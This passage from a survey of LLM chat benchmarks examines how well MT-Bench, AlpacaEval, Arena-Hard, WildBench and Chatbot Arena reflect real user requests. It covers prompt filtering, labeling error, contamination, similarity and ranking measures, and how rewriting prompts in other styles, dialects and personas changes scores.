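The participants chose the intent themselves from a list of six, and could add their own if none fitted. The two languages differ considerably:

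| Intent | English (1,014 cases) | Chinese (832 cases) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 37% | 24% | 31% |
| Professional problems | 18% | 42% | 29% |
| Advice | 17% | 11% | 15% |
| Creative ideas | 12% | 9% | 10% |
| Leisure | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Help with a text | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The difference may come from how participants were recruited rather than from language or culture. People who take paid surveys on Prolific and people who see a link on WeChat probably have different jobs and ages, and may use different chatbots. Whatever the cause, an English list translated into Chinese would have had too few professional problems for the Chinese participants.

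Requests for help with a text, such as the letter to the phone company, make up only 7% of URS (124 cases, 81 of them in English). In Ceron and colleagues' count, content creation accounted for 56% of WildChat queries. Part of the gap arises because URS puts requests for creative ideas in a separate category. Participants may also have withheld private letters and unfinished essays.

MixEval (Ni et al., 2024) also starts from what people ask. It matches queries from the web with similar questions in existing benchmarks, then tests models on those questions rather than on the queries themselves. The web queries influence which subjects come up and how often, while the wording and task form come from the older benchmarks. This gives evaluators questions with known answers and makes them less dependent on the preferences of an LLM judge. However, a matched question can keep the subject of a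 query but lose its purpose. For example, a search about a disputed phone bill might be matched with a question about consumer law, but probably not with a request to write a letter.

### What the lists cover

Every prompt in the following table is typed text. Lin and colleagues estimated the shares for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and the Chatbot Arena row describes data from 2025.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of prompts | Languages | Turns | Categories | Scoring |
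|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | The designers | English | 2 | Eight task categories | LLM judge gives a score |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Five older test sets | English | 1 | Information seeking over 50%, coding 6%, mathematics 3% | LLM judge compares with one reference model |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Chatbot Arena | English | 1 | Coding and debugging over 57% | LLM judge compares with one reference model |
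| WildBench | 1,024 | WildChat | English | 1 to 5 | Twelve task categories, in shares close to WildChat's | LLM judge gives a score or compares with three reference models |
| URS | 1,846 | Conversations that users submitted | English 55%, Chinese 45% | 1 | Six intents, from factual questions (31%) to help with a text (7%) | LLM judge gives a score with a reference answer at hand |
| Chatbot Arena | 140,000 conversations | Visitors to the site | Over 100, slightly more than half English | 18% have several | Coding 26%, creative writing 12%, mathematics 7% | Visitors vote |

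In the phone company example, customers send a photograph of the bill in 20% of cases. None of the six lists includes images, so their combined coverage would be at most 0.8. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench together have more than 2,300 prompts, but all are in English, and only WildBench includes prompts that continue a conversation.

Sources also disagree about what counts as a real request. Lin and colleagues mark AlpacaEval and MT-Bench as lacking prompts from real users, while LMSYS calls both "mixed". Whether AlpacaEval's prompts count as real depends on how the prompts in each of its five test sets were obtained, so the label "real" is of limited use when comparing benchmarks.

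### What the filters gain and what they remove

Benchmark designers filter out easy prompts because they show little about which of two models is better. Suppose model A wins 80% of comparisons with model B on difficult requests, while on easy ones both answers are fine and the judge picks at random. If a fifth of users' requests are difficult, A wins 56% of comparisons on a random sample and 80% on the difficult requests alone. With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the random sample is barely enough to show that A is better, while the filtered list shows it clearly. But the 80% figure overstates the difference users would notice, since they would prefer A's answer on only 56% of all their requests.

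LMSYS puts the ability to tell models apart first among its three aims for a benchmark, ahead of agreement with human preferences and freshness. Li and colleagues measure this ability as separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. With 20 models, separability was 87.4% on Arena-Hard and 22.6% on MT-Bench.

The filter explains only a small part of that gap. Li and colleagues also drew two random samples of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and had the judge compare each pair of answers once. These samples separated 74.7% and 76.3% of the model pairs, while Arena-Hard, scored the same way, separated 80.5%. AlpacaEval separated 83.2%, even though many of its questions are easy. MT-Bench's low figure is probably due more to its having only 80 questions and a judge that scores each answer by itself than to its questions being too easy.

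The filter helped more on WildChat. Li and colleagues ran their procedure on 150,000 queries, of which about 4,500, or 3%, fell into high-quality topics. A benchmark of 250 of these prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for 250 random ones. On both sources, the filter also brought model rankings closer to those from Chatbot Arena's votes. The 20 models ranged from GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-70B-chat, so many pairs were easy to tell apart with any prompts. The designers also had closer comparisons in mind, such as between two stages of the same training run. A filter might matter more there, but these results do not cover that case.

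Filtering removes most prompts, since only 17.9% of the sample of 75,000 scored six or more. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to label over a million prompts and got about 20%. If each score is treated as a separate kind of request, Arena-Hard's coverage of its source is at most about 0.2.

Li, Chiang and Dunlap list ten prompts with their scores. "Hello" gets no points and "what is cake" gets one. A request for the opening of a short story about a man with an iPhone in the 1930s gets three. A request for a nutrient solution recipe for growing lettuce in water and a long question about running an email server at home each get six.

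A prompt must meet at least six of the seven criteria to pass, so it must meet at least two of the following three: complexity, problem-solving and technical accuracy. The letter to the phone company is specific and concerns real life, but it needs little problem-solving and no technical accuracy, so it gets at most five points and the filter removes it. Short factual questions fail too. Li and colleagues' example, who was president of the United States in 1975, meets only four criteria. Since almost no prompt meets all seven, nearly every prompt that passes lacks exactly one. All four examples with six points lack creativity.

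The filter therefore selects by intent as much as by difficulty. It removes most stories, everyday letters and quick lookups, and keeps technical problems. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the seven criteria may favor technical subjects.

Careless writing by itself does not count against a prompt. One of the examples with six points asks for computer graphics code that can "gennrate at least 5 colors", and the lettuce grower used neither capitals nor punctuation. A hastily written technical question could still get into Arena-Hard, while a simple request could not, however carefully worded. The selection removes short, vague requests, so if people who write carelessly send more of those, the benchmark will also contain less careless writing.

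WildBench filters less strictly. It keeps a task if at least one of the three models rates it as medium or harder, and its final sampling preserves each category's share. But the tasks within each category are harder than the ones users sent, and the minimum length excludes requests such as "Tell me what bitcoin is", a case in URS. A benchmark can therefore match its source's share of information-seeking prompts but include none of the simple questions that make up much of that category in the source.

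Model rankings on Chatbot Arena change when only hard prompts are counted. Li, Chiang and Dunlap made a separate leaderboard from the prompts with six or more points. Visitors' votes determine the ranking, as on the general leaderboard, so no LLM judge is needed. On all English prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, performed about as well as an early version of GPT-4. On the hard prompts, it fell well behind, and Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The scoring procedure can't explain these changes because it is the same on both leaderboards. The prompts may not be the only cause, though, since people who send hard prompts may also vote differently from other visitors.

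Both rankings are valid. A developer who needs an assistant for difficult technical work learns more from the hard prompts. A phone company that mainly gets simple questions could have chosen the small model, which is much cheaper, and few customers would have noticed. Filtering for hard prompts becomes misleading when someone quotes the results as if they applied to users in general.

SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a summary of the project's software, describes a second version of Arena-Hard with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. The creative writing prompts fill one of the gaps left by the original criteria, but the summary doesn't mention everyday requests that are neither hard nor creative.

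### Chatbot Arena as a live source

Chatbot Arena uses whatever prompts its visitors type rather than a fixed list, and its ranking changes with each day's votes. The prompts therefore include the simple requests that Arena-Hard leaves out, although the operators limit repetition. Many first-time visitors type only a greeting, and Li, Chiang and Dunlap reduced each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts to 25 occurrences, which removed 8.6% of the votes.

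In July 2025 the operators, by then called LMArena, released 140,000 conversations. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* gives the share of prompts in each of seven categories, for prompts sent through the site's new interface, which launched on May 27. The categories overlap, since a coding request can also be a hard prompt.

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 37.3% |
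| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| Several turns | 17.8% |
| Long request | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% |

Coding is less than half as common among these prompts as in the first version of Arena-Hard. The two figures come from different years and labeling methods, but the gap is large, and the seven criteria are a good reason to expect it.

The shares also show how much a change of labeling model can matter. Instruction following, meaning prompts with explicit requirements for the answer, had fallen sharply compared with earlier data. LMArena attributes most of the drop to its switch from Llama-3-70B-Instruct to DeepSeek-V3 as the labeling model. Two error rates show why. Recall is the share of true cases that a model finds, and precision is the share of its positive labels that are correct. Together they determine how the measured share relates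 to the true one:

$$\text{measured share} = \text{true share} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

On LMArena's small test set, the old model had a recall of 0.886 and a precision of 0.566 for instruction following, so it overstated the share of such prompts by a factor of 1.57. The new model has a recall of 0.698 and a precision of 0.886, which gives 0.79 times the true share. If the test set is typical, switching models would halve the reported share even if visitors kept sending the same prompts.

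For hard prompts, the same calculation gives factors of 0.63 and 0.76, an increase of about a fifth. The share of hard prompts rose from about 20% in May 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, but the new labeling model alone would have raised it to only about 24%. The rest of the increase may be real, for example because visitors brought harder problems as the models improved. However, LMArena took the correct labels for its test set from four other language models, so even these error rates are relative to those models' labels.

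A live source offers some protection against memorized answers if its prompts are new. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. It counted two prompts as duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity of 0.7 or higher, a threshold the researchers chose by looking at examples. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day. Less than 1% of prompts appeared in widely used benchmarks.

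Many of the duplicates were greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data, or prompts that the same person sent again to see how two other models would respond. Others were well-known trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". These became more frequent when a company released a new model, and the share of new prompts fell noticeably in the week of August 8, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. People ask such questions to test a model and don't need the answer, which makes Chatbot Arena's visitors a special population, as WildChat's are.

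A set of new prompts can still cover few kinds of request, since questions about a thousand different bugs would all count as new. The 75% figure is good evidence that memorizing old prompts would not prepare a model for Chatbot Arena, but a developer could still train a model for the kinds of request that are common there.

### Which lists still change

Chatbot Arena is the only one of these benchmarks that gets new prompts simply by operating. Arena-Hard has a second version, which dates from 2025 or later because it uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. Lin and colleagues planned regular updates to WildBench and released two versions, in March and May 2024. They also arranged for WildChat's maintainers to withhold the conversations used in WildBench, so that developers would not accidentally train on them.

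LMSYS lists MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as static. AlpacaEval's judge, reference model and length correction have changed, but it still uses the 805 prompts that Dubois and colleagues put together in 2023. The cases in URS date from February 2024 or earlier. All of these lists predate the widespread use of chatbots that search a user's email or fill in forms, so none can measure how well a model would handle the phone customer's dispute from start to finish.

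## How the match between a benchmark and real use is measured

Some gaps in a benchmark are easy to spot by reading its prompts, such as the lack of photographs in AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. It is harder to notice that a benchmark has three times as many factual questions as it should, or that its prompts are tidier than what most users type. Researchers measure such mismatches by sorting test prompts and user requests into the same categories, by comparing the texts numerically, or by checking whether the benchmark ranks models in the same order as Chatbot Arena's visitors do. A benchmark can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

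### Comparing shares

The most direct approach is to classify a set of test prompts and a sample of user requests with the same taxonomy. People or a model label every item, and researchers then compare each category's share of the test prompts with its share of the user requests.

In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) measured how well a benchmark matches real use for questions about the climate. They took 1,706 user requests from WildChat, 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,033 from ClimateQ&A, a climate chatbot for the French public. The benchmark was ClimaQA, which has 3,083 graduate-level questions that language models wrote from textbooks.

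To build a list of topics, the researchers let a model describe each text in its own words, which produced 10,730 labels, and then had a model merge labels with the same meaning. Six runs with different settings produced between 170 and 722 topics, so the researchers made the final list of 25 by hand. For intent and answer form, they wrote fixed lists of 29 types each, plus "other" categories. GPT-5-mini then gave each question up to three labels per list, in order of relevance. When a question has two labels, the first counts for two thirds and the second for one third.

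| | More common in ClimaQA | More common among users |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Atmospheric science, by about 63 percentage points | Climate policy and finance, energy transition |
| Intent | Fact lookup, at about 60% of questions, some 40 points above users | General advice, practical writing such as emails and reports |
| Answer form | Single values, brief statements, multiple choice | Paragraphs and lists |

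The excess of fact lookup might be due entirely to the excess of questions about atmospheric science. To test this, Liu and colleagues compared only the questions on that topic, and the differences in intent and form remained.

The 60% figure is less certain than it looks. Six people checked the labels on a sample of 150 texts, and their pairwise agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for topic, 0.66 for intent and 0.74 for form. But they checked only the broad categories, in which looking up a fact and defining a concept both count as information retrieval. Published examples suggest that the finer labels are unreliable. A multiple-choice question about how aerosols alter the atmosphere's radiative balance is labeled as fact lookup, while an open question about how cloud droplets would respond to a change is labeled as reasoning. ClimaQA also has many fill-in-the-blank questions that really are lookups,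 so better labeling probably wouldn't eliminate the gap, though it might reduce it.

The measured gaps between the benchmark and real use depend on where the user requests come from. Half come from ClimateQ&A, whose users look up facts and ask for explanations, while people who bring up climate with a general chatbot more often want it to write something. ClimaQA is the only benchmark in the comparison, so the results don't show that climate benchmarks in general have the same faults.

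To compare whole lists of shares at once, the researchers used cosine similarity:

$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{\sum_k p_k q_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}}$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of category $k$ in the two sets. The result is 1 when the two sets have identical shares and 0 when they have no category in common. Topic similarity among the three user sources was 0.94 to 0.98.

A high cosine similarity can hide a missing category, because large categories dominate the sums used to calculate it. In the phone company example, 50% of customers want a letter, 30% ask whether they must pay and 20% send a photograph of the bill. A suite with 62.5% letters, 37.5% questions about paying and no photographs has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the customers' requests. Even a suite of only letters reaches 0.81. The differences for each category are more useful than the single number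 because they show the 20-point shortfall in photographs directly.

A benchmark that matches real use on one dimension may not match it on others. Liu and colleagues found that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change resemble users' requests in topic, with similarities of 0.82 to 0.88, and they recommend the reports as a source of benchmark questions. Benchmark builders would still have to turn the reports' paragraphs into questions. ClimaQA used models to do this with textbooks, and most of the resulting questions were fact lookup. The same could happen with the climate reports unless builders also follow Liu and colleagues' advice to match intent and form.

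### Comparing texts with embeddings

A taxonomy only reveals differences that its authors thought of. An alternative is to turn each text into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity between texts. The average over all pairs then measures how alike two sets $A$ and $B$ are:

$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B}\cos\big(e(a), e(b)\big)$$

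where $e(a)$ is the embedding of text $a$. No one has to define categories or label anything.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two lists of harmful requests for testing whether a model refuses, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It measured similarity with neural embeddings and with TF-IDF, an older technique that counts the words in each text and gives rare words more weight. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 with TF-IDF and 0.19 with neural embeddings. The average similarity between the benchmarks and the user queries was only 0.057 and 0.055, respectively.

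The two techniques agree, so the gap is probably not a quirk of either one. However, the comparison lacks a baseline, because Kaur doesn't report how similar the user queries are to one another. User queries cover so many subjects that two picked at random may have little in common, in which case even a perfectly representative sample would have a low average similarity to the rest of the log. If the similarity among user queries were also about 0.06, the low value would mostly reflect their variety. The higher similarity within the benchmarks would still show that their prompts are much alike.

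Two other measures compare the overall distributions instead of averaging over pairs, and their results are less clear. The distances were 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks and 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and the user queries. Kaur concludes that both benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region of harmful requests. But if the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the user queries, they can't overlap very much.

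A list of harmful requests should differ from ordinary use. Kaur points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents only part of what a deployed model receives. Deployed models also receive deliberate attacks, some of them in code, in other languages or disguised as role-play. AdvBench could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intended. The measured gap doesn't show whether this is the case, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

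The study also explains why a mismatch matters even when a model passes every test. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.57%, but only for requests from the same distribution as the test. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of request and no other, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 prompts in the test distribution but 30% of real requests. The model would still have about a 95% chance of passing all 520 tests. Similarly, a high win rate on typed letters doesn't guarantee any minimum performance on photographed bills without separate evidence that performance on the two is related.

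Embeddings detect unusual wording poorly. If a polite customer and a hurried one both want a letter about the same 84-dollar charge, an embedding that captures meaning well will put their requests close together. TF-IDF reacts to spelling and word choice, but it reacts equally to a change of subject. Suh and Chang's classifier experiment with matched chat logs comes closer to isolating wording, but doesn't fully separate it from intent.

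### Coverage of a model's own concepts

The individual numbers in an embedding usually have no meaning a person could name, so a low similarity doesn't show what is missing. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with a sparse autoencoder. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild one layer's numbers from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. This restriction tends to produce features that each respond to one recognizable thing, such as football or programming errors. Another language model names each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The researchers call the named features concepts.

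To score a benchmark, they run its texts through the model and average each concept's activation over the tokens of a text, so that long texts don't count for more. If $s_{c,i}$ is this average for concept $c$ in text $i$, and the dictionary has $K$ concepts, the coverage of concept $c$ is

$$\chi_c = \frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i s_{c',i}}$$

A score of 3 means the concept is three times as active as the average concept in that benchmark. A concept's score for a suite is the mean of its scores across the suite's benchmarks. A concept is "missing" if its score is practically zero, and the lowest-scoring tenth of the remaining concepts count as "underrepresented".

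With Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts were missing from ten common benchmarks, about 1% of the total. They include "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". The second describes something a chatbot would say. The score uses the benchmarks' input text, which is largely exam-style questions, so this concept might be absent even if a good answer would require it.

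Inspecting the benchmarks confirmed gaps in two cases. Low scores suggested that MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, was missing some history questions, and a keyword search and manual review found none on the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. In SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs, compilation and computer security scored low, and none of its twelve source projects is a compiler or a security tool.

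Other results look like false alarms. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the concepts missing from the same ten benchmarks include "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although two of the ten are mathematics tests. Either the name doesn't fit the feature, or the feature responds only to certain kinds of mathematical text. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changes the scores, but with another model's dictionary, only the broad themes matched. Anyone adding prompts should therefore check each gap by reading the benchmark, as the researchers did for MMLU.

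The formula uses no data on user requests, which is a bigger problem for judging the match with real use. It compares each concept with the average concept in the benchmark, but users can't be expected to ask about football and regulatory law equally often. The lowest tenth of concepts also always counts as "underrepresented", even in a suite exactly proportional to real use.

An evaluator could compare a benchmark with real use by computing the same scores for the benchmark and a chat log. Bohacek and colleagues scored conversations from Chatbot Arena, but they included the models' answers as well as the users' prompts. Numbered steps had some of the best coverage, which may reflect how chatbots write rather than what people ask. To compare only the requests, the evaluator would have to leave out the answers.

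### Comparing model rankings

Designers of chat benchmarks usually offer a different kind of evidence. They test a group of models, rank them by score and compare the ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close they are to a straight line.

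| Benchmark | Chatbot Arena ranking | Correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, pairwise comparison | Hard English prompts, top models | 0.98 (Pearson) | Lin and colleagues |
| WildBench, single scores | Hard English prompts, top models | 0.95 (Pearson) | Lin and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | Hard English prompts, top models | 0.91 (Pearson) | Lin and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | All English prompts | 0.932 (Spearman) | Li and colleagues |
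| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | Hard English prompts, adjusted for style | 0.986 (Spearman) | Li and colleagues |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | All English prompts | 0.919 (Spearman) | Li and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | All English prompts | 0.899 (Spearman) | Li and colleagues |

Arena-Hard's designers got the 0.986 they advertise by correcting both rankings for answer length and formatting and by counting only votes on hard prompts, which resemble Arena-Hard's own.

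These figures depend on both the prompts and the judge. When Li and colleagues kept Arena-Hard's prompts and changed only the LLM judge, the correlation with the ranking for all English prompts ranged from 0.705 with Llama-3-70B to 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A low correlation can therefore come from a poor judge even if the prompts are fine.

A high correlation doesn't require representative prompts. Coding is much more common in Arena-Hard than on Chatbot Arena, yet their rankings agree closely, probably because models that are good at coding tend to be good at other things too. For the same reason, MixEval, which takes its questions from older benchmarks, could in principle rank models correctly without containing any requests to write a letter.

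Li and colleagues ranked models with filtered WildChat prompts and again with random ones. The filtered prompts' ranking had a correlation of 0.915 with Chatbot Arena's, and the random prompts' only 0.455, even though the random prompts better represented WildChat. Noise is unlikely to explain the low figure, because the random prompts still separated most model pairs clearly. WildChat's users may want different things than Chatbot Arena's visitors do, or the judge may decide by length and formatting when both answers to an easy request are fine.

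### Why close models are a harder case

The models in these comparisons differ widely. In Lin and colleagues' results, Chatbot Arena ratings range from 980 for Gemma-2B to 1293 for GPT-4o. A researcher with a new fine-tuning method usually compares two versions of one model, and a correlation across such a wide range is little evidence that the benchmark can rank those two versions correctly.

Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models and gets the order wrong in every pair of neighbors, so that it swaps first and second place, third and fourth, and so on. All 20 models are then off by one rank, and

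$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{20 \times 399} = 0.985$$

This is practically the same as Arena-Hard's best result. The benchmark would have picked the worse model in all ten of the closest comparisons.

The range of models also affects Pearson's correlation. Assume that each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a deviation that depends on the particular prompts and judge, and that the deviations on the benchmark and on Chatbot Arena are unrelated but equally large. The expected correlation is

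$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of ability among the models and $\sigma_e$ that of the deviations. If the deviations have a standard deviation of 2 points and ability one of 10, the correlation is 0.96. Among similar models whose ability has a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same benchmark has a correlation of 0.2.

Such reversals occur in actual results. Starling-7B-beta, a small fine-tuned model, scores higher than Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both WildBench and Arena-Hard, but its Chatbot Arena rating is 33 points lower. On the usual Elo scale, visitors would therefore prefer Llama's answer about 55% of the time. This gap is small, but many of the gains reported in papers on fine-tuning are also small.

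Fine-tuning may also improve a model on only one kind of request, so that its coding performance can stop matching its performance on other tasks. Lin and colleagues list a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO, a preference optimization method. Its win rate rose from 20.6 to 33.8 on Arena-Hard and from 22.9 to 44.7 on AlpacaEval, after correction for answer length. That put it above Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval (40.5) but far below it on Arena-Hard (60.4). The two benchmarks thus give different estimates of how much SimPO helped, even though both correlate well with Chatbot Arena. The SimPO version has no Chatbot Arena rating in these results, so they can't show which benchmark is closer to visitors' preferences.

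Rank correlation hides uncertainty about close models, so Li and colleagues add a measure called "confidence agreement". A pair of models scores one if both rankings confidently place them in the same order, minus one if the orders differ, and zero if either ranking doesn't separate them confidently. The average over all pairs is 90.9% for Arena-Hard and 26.6% for MT-Bench. Both figures exceed the benchmarks' separability, which the published definition doesn't allow, so the researchers must have calculated the measure somewhat differently. The gap between the two benchmarks is still informative, because their Spearman correlations are only about three points apart.

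### Which faults each method can detect

| Method | Missing kind of request | Wrong proportions | Unrepresentative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a common taxonomy | Yes, if the taxonomy has a category for it | Yes | Only if the labels include writing style |
| Average embedding similarity | Not reliably, because averages hide it | No, a low value can have other causes | Not reliably, because subject and wording mix |
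| Sparse autoencoder coverage | Yes, for concepts the model represents, with false alarms | Only with scores for user requests to compare | Possibly, if some concepts capture style |
| Correlation of model rankings | No | No | No |

Embeddings are more useful for finding requests that the benchmark misses if the evaluator looks up the most similar test prompt for each user request instead of averaging. Requests without a close match are candidates for new test prompts, and a person can read them to see what they have in common.

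Comparing a benchmark with a log can't reveal kinds of use that the log doesn't record. For example, if a phone company stores only the text of its customers' messages, the photos of bills they send will be missing from both the log and the benchmark, and the two will appear to match.

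## Writing style, dialect and language: what changes when only the wording changes

A benchmark with unusually tidy prompts is misleading only if models answer untidy ones differently. To test this, researchers rewrite the same requests in other styles and compare the scores. They have tried imitations of different writers, dialect grammar, learners' English and typing errors. Nonstandard wording usually lowers scores, but several of the largest published effects are due in large part to how the researchers calculated them or to rewrites that changed more than the style.

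### Asking for the same thing twice

The evaluator takes a prompt $x_i$, writes a version $x_i'$ with the same content in different words, checks that the content has survived, and gives both to the model. If $s_M(x)$ is the score of model $M$ on prompt $x$, the average loss from the new wording is

$$\Delta_M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s_M(x_i) - s_M(x_i')\big]$$

Testing the same requests in both wordings measures the effect of wording more precisely. Suppose that among 500 requests, the new wording turns 30 successes into failures and 20 failures into successes. The success rate falls by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the evaluator had instead compared 500 polite requests with 500 unrelated hurried ones, at a success rate of about 60%, the standard error would have been 3.1 points.

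For a comparison between two models, or between a model before and after fine-tuning, the important quantity is the difference between their losses, $\Delta_A - \Delta_B$. If hurried wording lowers both versions' scores by five points, the measured benefit of fine-tuning stays the same. If it lowers only the fine-tuned version's score by five points, a three-point gain on polite prompts becomes a two-point deficit on hurried ones.

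The calculation assumes that both versions ask for the same thing. If the phone customer's hurried message leaves out that the contract ended in May, the letter will be weaker because a fact is missing, whatever the style. Rewriters easily change more than the wording. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) shows this with paired tweets that earlier researchers had used to test models for bias. Each pair has a tweet in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and a crowdworker's version of it in standard American English.

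The crowdworkers were told to correct punctuation, spell out abbreviations and remove emoticons, so the pairs differ in formality as well as dialect. They also deleted swear words they had been told to keep. In over 10% of the pairs that contained common swear words, the original had more of them than its translation. A model that reacts badly to swearing would therefore appear biased against the dialect.

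### Imitating 1,200 writers

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had a language model rewrite test questions in the voices of 1,200 invented people. They began with 100 short character descriptions, or personas, such as a tour guide in Minnesota or a fan of Rafael Nadal who plays casual tennis. They then made twelve versions of each persona, each with one added attribute: a native language, level of education, age group, or label for gender or sexual identity. They told the model to keep the key information, add nothing, and refuse if it couldn't rephrase the text, but gave it no instructions about slang or grammar because they wanted the style to follow from the character.

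The three benchmarks were CoQA (passages with short-answer questions), CosmosQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and DS-1000 (programming tasks in data analysis). Ten open models, from 1 billion to 109 billion parameters, answered the original questions, the persona versions and a control version in standard American English. Because any rewriting can damage a text, the loss due to style is the difference in score between the persona version and the control.

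However, the control itself changes the reading level. On CoQA, it raises it from grade 8.8 in the original passages to 11.9. The personas with the worst results are at 8.1, close to the original, so plain language alone probably doesn't explain their low scores.

Rewriting a passage can remove facts needed to answer questions about it. In one published example, the original passage says a neighbor's daughter bought the house next door last October and is now in Shanghai. The rewrite says she bought it "a while back" and is in China, so a reader can no longer answer questions about the month or the city. To catch such cases, Truong and colleagues asked a second model whether the correct answer still followed from the new text, and they kept a passage if at least 75% of its questions passed. Up to a quarter of the questions on a kept passage could therefore have lost their answers, although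 they report no meaningful difference when they removed questions one by one instead.

They tested several models as checkers on 77 answers they had deliberately falsified. Qwen-3-32b accepted none of them and Gemma-3-27b accepted 13%. They then used both models, which agreed on about 85% of the rewrites, but based the published figures on Gemma, which they describe as the more cautious of the two. Including the disputed cases lowered the scores about 88% of the time. The researchers conclude that their figures understate the harm done by style, but the disputed rewrites are the ones most likely to have lost information, so we would expect them to score lower even if style had no effect.

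The researchers ranked the personas by score and compared the best quarter with the worst. They report average gaps of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points on CoQA, CosmosQA and DS-1000. These cannot be percentage points, because Qwen-3-32b scored only 0.14 on CoQA with the best personas and so could not have lost 20 points. Between the best and worst personas, its score fell from 0.14 to 0.12 on CoQA, from 0.78 to 0.73 on CosmosQA and from 0.18 to 0.12 on DS-1000. Those are losses of 2, 5 and 6 points, or about 14%, 6% and 33% in relative terms. The relative losses fit the published averages, and the caption of the chart behind those averages also calls them relative.

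Choosing the groups by their scores also guarantees some gap, because a persona can land in the bottom quarter by bad luck. One way to tell luck from a real effect is to check whether different models do badly on the same personas. They do on CoQA, where the average correlation between models is 0.84. The correlation is 0.44 on DS-1000 and only 0.07 on CosmosQA, where knowing that a style hurts one model is almost no help in predicting whether it hurts another.

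Scoring may explain part of the agreement on CoQA. A program scores each answer by its similarity to one that people wrote for the original passage. If the original mentions an iPad and the rewrite a tablet, a model that answers "tablet" has understood the text but gets a lower score. Every model would lose points on the same rewrites, so the correlation would be high even if none of them had trouble with the style. CosmosQA doesn't have this problem because the model picks one of four fixed options.

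Most of the ten models moved only one or two places in the rankings when Truong and colleagues replaced the original questions with the worst personas' versions, which is unsurprising because the models differ so much in ability. To see what could happen among closer competitors, they inserted the ten models' scores into the public DS-1000 leaderboard and found changes ranging from a drop of 19 places to a rise of 14. But the simulation leaves all the other models' scores unchanged. Models tend to do badly on some of the same personas, so the others would probably lose points too, making the real changes smaller.

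Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Nine of them were "less than high school-educated" and four were elderly. However, a model wrote the questions, not people from these groups, and the published example of an uneducated writer includes the phrase "talks English good". Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the personas do not show how real groups write and that they are testing models' own assumptions about language. Harvey and colleagues advise against using language models to imitate how groups write, citing evidence that the models exaggerate dialect and portray groups as outsiders would. The experiment therefore shows that rewording can change scores, but not how much worse a particular group of customers would fare.

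### Dialect by rule

A more controlled way to change the wording is to apply known grammar rules. The program Multi-VALUE does this using a database in which linguists recorded 235 features of English dialects and how common each is. For example, it can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". Speakers of several dialects checked whether samples of its output were grammatical.

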